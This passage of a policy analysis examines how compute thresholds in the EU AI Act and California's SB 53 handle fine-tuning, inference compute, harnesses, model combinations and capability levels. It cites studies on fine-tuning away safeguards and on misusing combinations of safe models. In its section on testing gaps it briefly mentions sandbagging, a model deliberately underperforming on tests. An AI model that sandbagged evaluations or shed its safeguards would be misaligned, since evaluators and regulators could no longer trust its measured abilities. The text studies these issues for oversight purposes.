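The table shows how the guidelines divide the duties between the original provider and a modifier.

| Duty | Original provider | Modifier, up to one third | Modifier, above one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | For the modification only |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | No | For the new data only |
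| Representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | If the model has systemic risk | No | If the original model has systemic risk |

The last row matters most for safety. A modifier who passes one third on a model with systemic risk takes on all of these duties, because the Commission presumes the new version is as capable as the original. Below one third, the modifier has none of them, even if the new version is more dangerous.

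The original provider keeps its duties for the model it released. The Commission justifies the one-third line partly by arguing that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and allow for them in its own assessment. Mondaq lists the possibility of removing safeguards among the factors that can influence systemic risk under the Act. The law may therefore cover light fine-tuning of a model with systemic risk indirectly, through the original provider's assessment before release.

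The EU doesn't require such an assessment for a model without systemic risk, which includes most models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The original provider has to document the model and respect copyright, while someone who fine-tunes it lightly has no duties as a model provider. Neither has to assess whether the fine-tuned version could help with a cyberattack.

The two parties' duties may also start at different times. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that it is unclear what someone who substantially modifies such a model in the meantime must do. They advise companies on compliance, and their cases suggest that ordinary businesses are far below the one-third threshold. One firm sold chatbots built on GPT-4, to which it had added instructions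 and access to clients' documents. It concluded that it was not a model provider but kept technical records anyway.

A company that builds a modified model into a product may still have duties as the provider of an AI *system*, depending on what the system is for. An amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026 bans systems intended to create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent this. The ban applies equally to small fine-tuned image models and large ones. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

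These provisions do little to constrain a person who modifies a model at home to commit a crime. The duties for general-purpose models apply to those who place a model on the market in the course of commercial activity, which this person never does. Lowering the one-third threshold would subject more companies to the duties but would not affect this person.

### What changes when the weights are open

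Developers of open-weight models already have lighter duties if the model poses no systemic risk and its licence lets anyone use, change and share it free of charge. They do not have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes this exemption as part of a layered design, in which providers of the most capable models have the full set of duties whether or not the weights are open.

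The Commission applies the exemption narrowly. A licence that forbids commercial use, or requires separate permission above a certain number of users, does not qualify. But a developer can keep the exemption while including proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety. Such restrictions give the developer grounds to sue a company that breaks them, but they have little effect on an anonymous user.

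The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may also be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the original provider has modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, the provider usually keeps the altered weights on its own computers. If the provider counts as the modifier, the new version remains part of its own model, whatever share of compute the customer used. The provider can also inspect the customer's data, monitor how people use the new version and shut it down.

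The original developer can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights, so the most useful time to examine what others could do with an open-weight model is before release.

### The rule in 2026

The one-third rule seems to have stayed the same in 2026. On 1 May, the European Commission's publication page for the guidelines still gave only the original date of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's summary of the July amendments lists none about people who modify models. The summary dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, which conflicts with the Commission's page, but it describes the same threshold as in 2025.

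CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, according to a newer set of Commission questions and answers, responsibility may shift with the extent of the modification and with operational control over the resulting model. Operational control would be a useful criterion alongside compute because it identifies the party that can still correct a fault.

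The EU's fixed threshold for modifiers of models with systemic risk is defined as a third of its main compute threshold, so a change to the main threshold would change both. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex listed a review of the main threshold among the year's priorities. If the Commission raised it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the fixed threshold for modifiers would also rise tenfold.

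Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It expects few modifiers to become providers for now and describes the one-third rule as "primarily forward-looking".

### Third parties' versions in California

SB 53 appears to count only each developer's own training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with a further 5 × 10^25. The total passes 10^26, but probably neither company would be a frontier developer. In the EU, the second company would be the provider of the new version, since it used 83% of the original compute, which is more than one-third.

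Under SB 53, the developer of an original model already above 10^26 operations remains responsible for that model and any changes it later makes to it, but no clause makes anyone responsible for a third party's lightly fine-tuned version. If that version caused a critical safety incident, the modifier would probably have no duty to report it, and the original developer could argue that the version was no longer its model.

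California's vetoed SB 1047 was clearer than the EU rule. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* explains that the bill's provision on expensive fine-tuning would have treated a covered model as a new covered model if it was retrained with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The bill would still have covered unmodified copies and copies fine-tuned with less compute, in a separate category called "covered model derivatives". But that category would not have included versions of models that started below the main threshold, as most open-weight models do.

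### A proposed line at 15%

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, focuses mainly on how developers could have avoided President Biden's executive order. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer who trained a model to just below that figure and then fine-tuned it extensively might have escaped the order, even though a new model trained with the same total would have been covered.

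They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one step or several combined. They decided against counting all fine-tuning, which the EU does for a provider's own model, because fine-tuning is so common and usually costs less than 1% as much as the original training, sometimes less than 0.01%. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

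The figure comes from a scaling law. In the data they used, a model's prediction error on new text varied by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute, so they treated a fall of 2% as the smallest reliable improvement. In that law the error falls with the 0.15th power of compute, and a 2% fall therefore requires

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more, which they rounded up to 15%. By the same formula, the Commission's one third corresponds to a fall of about 4%, and fine-tuning at 1% corresponds to a fall of about 0.15%.

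This derivation assumes that additional training resembles the original training. Fine-tuning usually doesn't, because the modifier chooses data for a particular purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of models before and after fine-tuning that used less than 10% of the original compute. Fine-tuning markedly changed test scores, particularly on narrow tasks such as mathematics. In a footnote, they also quote a report that one method drastically improved performance on practical tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. They regard such cases as exceptions to the rule that fine-tuning rarely changes general ability, but someone who wants a model to have one dangerous skill doesn't need to change its general ability.

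Any threshold set as a percentage of training compute measures how much compute a modifier used, but the change in risk depends on what the compute was used for. A company could retrain a model on 6 trillion tokens of Finnish and Estonian text and become its provider, while somebody who used a ten-thousandth of the data to make the model more useful to criminals would not. Lowering the threshold from one third to 15% would hardly help. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would fall from 2 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still 15 times the compute of a typical fine-tuning run.

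Endal and colleagues make the same objection to the Commission's line. They cite the scholars Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who sort modifications by kind. Hacker and Holweg consider fine-tuning, distillation and tampering with parameters to be substantial changes, but not adjusting a model's settings or giving it documents to consult. Their approach tracks the danger more closely, but it would turn many people who fine-tune models for harmless reasons into providers. The EU's AI Office employs a little over 125 people, according to Uuk, or one for every 640 of those Llama versions. With a high compute line, small companies can at least find out quickly that they are exempt.

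One of the paper's examples is also hard to reconcile with its proposal. It states that a 15% rule would make models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations subject to the American threshold. But such a model would reach 10^26 only if fine-tuning added another 8.5 × 10^25, more than five times the original compute. The paper's claim that fewer than ten developers would be affected relies on the same 1.5 × 10^25 figure.

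Pistillo and Villalobos also examine *model reuse*, in which a developer uses an existing model to help train a new one. Besides distillation, they discuss two methods from reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", trained agents demonstrate a task to a new agent, which needed only about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch. In "reincarnation", a developer starts from an earlier agent's work, which cut the compute needed to match that agent by a factor of 10 to 15 and to surpass it by a factor of 2 to 5. These results come from separate experiments, mostly on particular tasks, so the paper's general figure of up to tenfold savings is a rough upper estimate.

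One proposal would cover any model that learned from a model above the threshold. Otherwise a developer could train a very large "teacher" model, never release it, and sell a smaller "student" that had learned from it. The Commission's guidelines instead exclude the compute used to train the teacher. SB 53 would cover the unreleased teacher but not its student.

### What modification does to an open-weight model

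Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards without removing its capabilities. The danger then depends largely on what the original model could do. Two studies from August 2025 examined this in different ways.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that OpenAI researchers ran on the company's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release. The larger version has 117 billion parameters. Acting as a skilled and well-funded attacker, the researchers trained the model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models on tests of dangerous abilities.

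The modified gpt-oss model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released that April and judged to be below "High" in both fields. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's own rules require strong safeguards before release. In biology, it means roughly that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach this level even after the training. The modified model may have added slightly to what other open-weight models already offered in biology.

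OpenAI's worst-case study is a better test of residual risk than a count of operations, because it measures the modified model directly. But OpenAI was judging its own product against a level it had set, and it wanted to release the model. The study covered only two fields and one company's training methods. It also compared the model with existing open-weight models, and if every developer adds only slightly to what is available, the total risk can still rise a long way. The result doesn't apply to the newer open-weight models that AISI found were only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and a worst-case study of those might well have a different result.

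OpenAI did not have to do the study under any compute threshold, because gpt-oss is below 10^25 FLOP, like the other open-weight models in Epoch's estimates. Another developer could release a model of the same size without testing what a modified version might do.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a developer can make an open-weight model harder to misuse by removing dangerous material from its training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on data from which automatic filters had removed text related to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about the removed subjects and no worse on unrelated tests.

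The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much further training as models with safeguards added after the main training run.

By the six-operations rule, training one of these models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the longest attempt to restore its knowledge took about 1.2 × 10^19. That is about 1/1,800 of the original compute, or 600 times less than the one-third threshold. Most safeguards in use in 2025 failed against far smaller attempts. The filters therefore made a large difference to what an attacker could achieve with the same compute, and no percentage threshold for modifiers could account for that difference.

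The models were very small by 2026 standards, and the tests measured knowledge as a proxy for the ability to cause harm. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the data that remains. Filtering out hacking knowledge would also be much harder, since a model needs most of it to write and repair ordinary software. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, for example through a search tool.

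## Models combined with other models, tools and computing time

A model's training compute covers only one set of trained parameters, but people use a system, which combines the model with an interface, software that passes text to and from it, often some tools and sometimes other models. The preamble to the EU AI Act states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own", a passage the European Commission quotes in its answers to common questions. A company or user can make a system more capable by giving the model more time to compute, better tools and software, or other models to work with, and none of these changes counts towards a threshold on training compute. For example, a search tool can supply facts that a developer kept out of the model's training data.

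### More computing time

The longer a model works on a task, the more inference compute it uses. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential use, in which the model reasons for longer or revises its work, from parallel use, in which it makes several separate attempts and a person or program picks the best or most common answer. Game-playing programs relied on extra inference compute long before chatbots did. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program for the board game Go, played far better when it used its neural network to search through possible moves than when the same network chose a move without searching.

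In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on recent language models. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 100 tasks from each of five tests. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when its working text grew too long, it summarised the earlier part and carried on. The table compares the results at each test's usual budget with those at the study's much larger budgets.

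| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
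| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The small gains in software engineering partly reflect token budgets that were already high. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two software tests by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On HealthBench, the models gained almost nothing from 600 times as many tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

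McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. This overstates how well a model would serve a user who couldn't tell the right answer from the wrong ones. Results on most of the tests fell when the researchers scored only the first or last answer. The problem is smaller in hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

Hacking is also where the gains look most persistent. On AISI's set of short hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI estimates that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that rises to roughly 14 hours. The compute an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would take, so the longest tasks are the first that an agent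 can't finish on a small budget. Progress between models released over the past year also looks about 60% faster at the larger budget.

Longer attacks show a similar pattern. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two simulated networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. The study found no plateau in models released up to February 2026, but McFadyen and colleagues later found that Mythos Preview levelled off on the larger network after completing most of the attack.

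AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* estimates that an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens costs around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, an increase that could move it into a more dangerous category. Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last.

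Most of this evidence comes from AISI, whose studies share some data. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern on its own hacking tasks, but results from METR suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

### Tools and controlling software

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task. It gives the model new information, carries out the actions the model outputs, and controls how much of the earlier work remains available to the model. Some harnesses also provide tools, such as a place to write and run programs.

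A harness can change a model's test score a lot. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trial and error. On the same day in September 2026, its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, published scores for OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

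The Standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the history when it grows long.

The best scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap appears at every setting. At "high", Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and at "none" it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The Provider Adapter achieved its higher scores without using more compute. Its best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run, and it used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both.

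OpenAI had found a likely reason two months earlier, while investigating the poor scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion.

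Using different harnesses can also make progress between models look larger than it is. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

Astra's training compute was the same in both tests, so a law based on training compute would treat the two set-ups the same way. The result does not show that the better harness made Astra dangerous, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warns that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. The Standard harness may only have hidden an ability that Astra already had, but this makes little practical difference to a regulator, because the people who run a model can choose the harness.

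ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built tools for each game, including programs to read the board, search for moves and check its predictions. ARC Prize describes results from this harness as "the combined performance of the model and its tools".

### Several models or many copies

Developers usually test one model at a time before release. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that this can miss a danger, because people can misuse two models together even when each is safe by itself. The combinations produced harmful material, such as insecure code and manipulative posts, at much higher rates than either model alone. The more capable model did not have to produce anything malicious.

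The experiments measured harmful outputs rather than damage to real victims, and the models they used are now old. But the results still undermine the assumption that a regulator can judge how much a model adds to risk by examining only that model's outputs. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers also test combinations of models for safety.

Copies of one model can also achieve more than a single copy. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 copies succeeds is

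1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places, so the real gain is usually smaller than the formula gives. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a fixed budget between several shorter attempts worked best for answering questions and worst for tasks in which the model builds on its earlier actions in a computer environment. The formula also assumes that the copies work separately, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages.

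### Combinations under the law

The compute thresholds in California's SB 53 and Article 51 of the EU AI Act apply to individual models. Neither law adds together the training compute of separate models that work as one system.

The EU counts some computing beyond a single training run. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains what to include in the total when a developer checks whether a model poses systemic risk. The cases in the last three rows of the table are not listed there, but follow from the guidelines' general definition.

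| Activity | Counted toward the model's total? |
|---|---|
| Merging the parameters of two models | Yes, the training of both |
| Generating training data that stays private | Yes, including data the developer discards |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Running the finished model for longer | No |
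| Adding tools or a better harness | No |
| Using two separate models in one system | No, each has its own total |

Suppose two models each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If a developer merges their parameters, the merged model's training compute totals 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the EU's threshold. Both models stay below the threshold if the developer keeps them separate and has them pass work to each other, even if the pair is more capable than the merged model would have been.

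EU law has other ways to regulate a model combined with tools or other models. An AI agent usually contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for both can apply. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as a systemic risk. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also consider the model's use in agents when managing risk. But someone first has to notice that a model below 10^25 FLOP deserves designation, and the preamble to the Act indicates that this may take time. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

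The duties on a system depend mainly on its purpose. The Act bans a few practices and sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as certain systems in law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Chatbots and AI-generated content have to be identified as such. All other systems have no obligations under this part of the Act. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that these would make up 85% of all AI systems.

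A general coding agent would probably face little more than the transparency rules, although somebody could use it to attack a network. The rules for systems depend mostly on the purpose the provider intends, so they are badly suited to a combination that becomes dangerous when a user applies it to a different purpose.

### Three models below California's threshold

A company could build a system from three models, each trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Each model would be above the EU's threshold but below California's threshold of 10^26. Their training would total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so a rule that added the figures together would put the system above California's threshold.

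The sum would still not measure what the models can do together. Models trained on similar data probably have similar skills, so the second and third may add little more than extra attempts. But if one is good at planning, another at programming and the third at finding mistakes, the system may complete tasks that none of them could complete alone. The sum is the same in both cases, and it also does not show how the system compares with a single model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

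Small specialised models expose the same weakness. Adding Evo 2, a genome model, to the system would raise the sum by less than 2% but let the system work in an entirely new field.

Adding up training compute gives no sensible total for copies of one model, because the developer trains the model only once, however many copies it runs. If the law counted that training once, a thousand cooperating copies of one of these models would total 4 × 10^25, below the threshold. If it counted the training again for every copy, they would total 4 × 10^28, about 80 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. But that method would give the same total for a busy chatbot service, which may run a thousand copies just to answer its customers.

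Adding up the training compute of combined models would also bring many harmless products under the law, such as a help desk that sends easy questions to one model and hard ones to another. It is unclear who would be responsible. Three developers might each have trained a model below the threshold, while the company that combined the models trained none of them and might replace one the next week.

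Regulators could not test every combination in advance, because the 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face alone form about 3.2 billion pairs. Reactive chemicals also have too many possible combinations to test.

### Whether to count inference compute

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU threshold, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's emerging approach, and finds that none of them imposes a duty tied to inference. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, considers this a serious gap. He suggests, without measuring this, that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer.

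The simplest remedy would be to add inference compute to the training total, but the amounts differ too much for the sum to mean anything. Take a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's R1, and give it 50 million tokens for one hacking task. At about two operations per active parameter for each token, and ignoring the extra work of handling long texts, the attempt uses

2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^7) ≈ 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP

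This is about a millionth of R1's training compute, or a little over three hours on one A100 processor at its rated speed, so adding it to the training total would barely change it.

A law could instead count all the inference a model performs over its lifetime, which for leading language models often far exceeds the training compute, according to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues. This total would mostly measure popularity. A chatbot that answers billions of simple questions would pass any such threshold long before a model that a few people use for serious attacks. Popularity can be a reason to regulate a model, but it is a different concern from what one person can do with it.

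Limiting the computing allowed for each task looks more promising, since AISI's results show what agents can achieve with a larger budget per attempt. But honest programmers and scientists also give agents long tasks. A limit low enough to stop the frauds that Puri studied would disrupt much legitimate work, because those frauds need less computing than ordinary business tasks.

Astra's results also count against a rule based on inference compute. With the better harness, Astra scored higher and used fewer tokens, so such a rule would have treated the more capable set-up as the smaller one. The gains from extra tokens also range from almost nothing on medical questions to a sevenfold increase in the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, so no single rate could convert inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute.

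Defenders of training thresholds also point out that inference compute varies with every use and that nobody can observe it before deployment. The second point applies less to models that a company hosts, because the company can record how many tokens each customer uses once the service is running. But a developer cannot know before release how much computing its customers will devote to a task, so regulators cannot use inference compute, as they use training compute, to identify a model before anyone has used it.

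Records of heavy use might still help a provider or investigator find a suspicious customer. Ansari notes that this would be harder than monitoring training, because training involves a few large customers running long jobs, while inference involves huge numbers of small requests, often generated by programs. An attacker could divide the work between several accounts. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than monitoring training runs does.

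He rates 20 methods for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and finds that the technical basis for 15 of them is already in commercial use. That rating assumes a cooperative provider and users of low to medium skill. None of the methods is adequate against a provider with the resources of a state, and fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model. A second reviewer checked only seven of his ratings, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two. The ratings also rely on evidence about large commercial providers, so they are weak evidence about a person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, where no provider can count the tokens.

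## Thresholds on capability and on harm

A regulator could set the threshold on a model's abilities, as measured by tests, instead of on compute. In principle, such a threshold would treat an efficiently trained Claude model, a genome model and a fine-tuned copy of someone else's model alike, however little compute their developers used. But someone has to decide which abilities matter and how to measure them.

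So far developers have made most of these decisions. Anthropic describes its original 2023 policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability.

### The levels at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model is High if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open a new one. OpenAI applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known (CB-1) and novel (CB-2) chemical or biological weapons. It also has thresholds for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research.

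| Level | What the model can do | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Add safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Add safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks from a general instruction | Add safeguards during development too |
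| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of catastrophic potential | Filter requests and protect the weights from theft |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace scarce world-leading specialists in developing new weapons as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use |

OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in its next model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. After more testing, it designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had therefore tightened its controls more than three weeks before it was confident that the model had crossed the threshold.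 A rule that applies whenever a developer cannot rule out an ability will miss fewer dangerous models than one that requires proof of that ability.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has "likely crossed" CB-1, according to hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. It also wrote that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

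Anthropic had reworded CB-2 two weeks before that judgement. The earlier text concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new text concerns whether a model could replace world-leading specialists, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new wording looks more demanding, but this does not prove Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold.

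OpenAI has also changed its rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the company used to promise not to release any model above "medium risk". Under the 2025 framework, it can release a model rated High with adequate safeguards. It may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, it would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. By 18 August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

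### How the laws use capability levels

California's SB 53 lets companies set their own capability thresholds. A large frontier developer must explain in its published safety framework how it sets and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the act does not specify which abilities or test scores should count.

Developers below the act's compute or revenue threshold do not need a framework, so they do not have to define a capability level, however dangerous their models are.

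The thresholds in a company's public policy may also differ from those it uses to comply with the law. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and according to a footnote, the company handles SB 53's thresholds in separate documents.

The EU AI Act sets its own standard for capability, "high-impact capabilities", but in words rather than test scores.

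### Abilities that tests miss

Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. If the model's true success rate is 30%, and the attempts are independent, the chance that three attempts would all fail is

0.7^3 ≈ 34%

If each attempt has about a 30% chance of producing a complete attack, a tester who stops after three attempts has about a one-in-three chance of never seeing one. A tester needs nine attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, or 59 if the true rate is 5%. An attacker needs only one success and can keep trying until the money runs out.

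Ten attempts also leave the true success rate uncertain. A standard method gives a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of three failures in a row could be from 81% down to 4%. Testers can reduce the problem by recording partial progress, because completing most of the steps is a warning sign even if the model never finishes.

More attempts would not correct a poor test set-up, such as an unsuitable harness or a small token budget. OpenAI acknowledges this and treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It tries to test models that have the best available tools and almost never refuse requests. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which OpenAI calls sandbagging.

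OpenAI can also stop testing a model before the most thorough tests begin. It first runs automated tests with preset scores that indicate a possible High or Critical ability. If a model stays below those scores, OpenAI's internal safety group may decide that no further action is needed. Laboratory studies and expert attacks on the model are optional at that stage. OpenAI also does not ordinarily require additional safeguards for a fine-tuned or distilled version of a model below High, unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in ability. This is a sensible way to save effort, but fine-tuning for one narrow skill could produce such an increase without anyone noticing.

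### Moderate help for many people

OpenAI designed its levels to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that makes many smaller crimes slightly easier can stay below both levels.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 criminals each cause $100,000 of damage a year through hacking. A new model writes some of their code and makes them 30% more productive, which adds $300 million of damage a year. The model does not automate whole attacks or find valuable flaws by itself, so it would probably not reach OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI notes that its other safeguards address many harms below its severe level. Those safeguards may prevent some of the $300 million, but the damage does not affect whether the model crosses the threshold.

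Anthropic's two weapons thresholds also leave a gap. CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training, and CB-2 concerns new weapons whose effects would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. If a model helped trained scientists develop a new but less destructive weapon, its ability would not fit either definition. The protections for a CB-1 model would still make misuse harder for those scientists, because they apply to everyone except approved users.

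### The laboratory trial

Most earlier studies of how much language models help people with biology relied on written tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only.

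The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Three of their five tasks formed a core series that modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

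Four people in the language-model group completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial was too small for such a difficult sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

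On measures of partial progress, participants who used the models did better on four of the five tasks and were more likely to reach each of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked except one. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching them.

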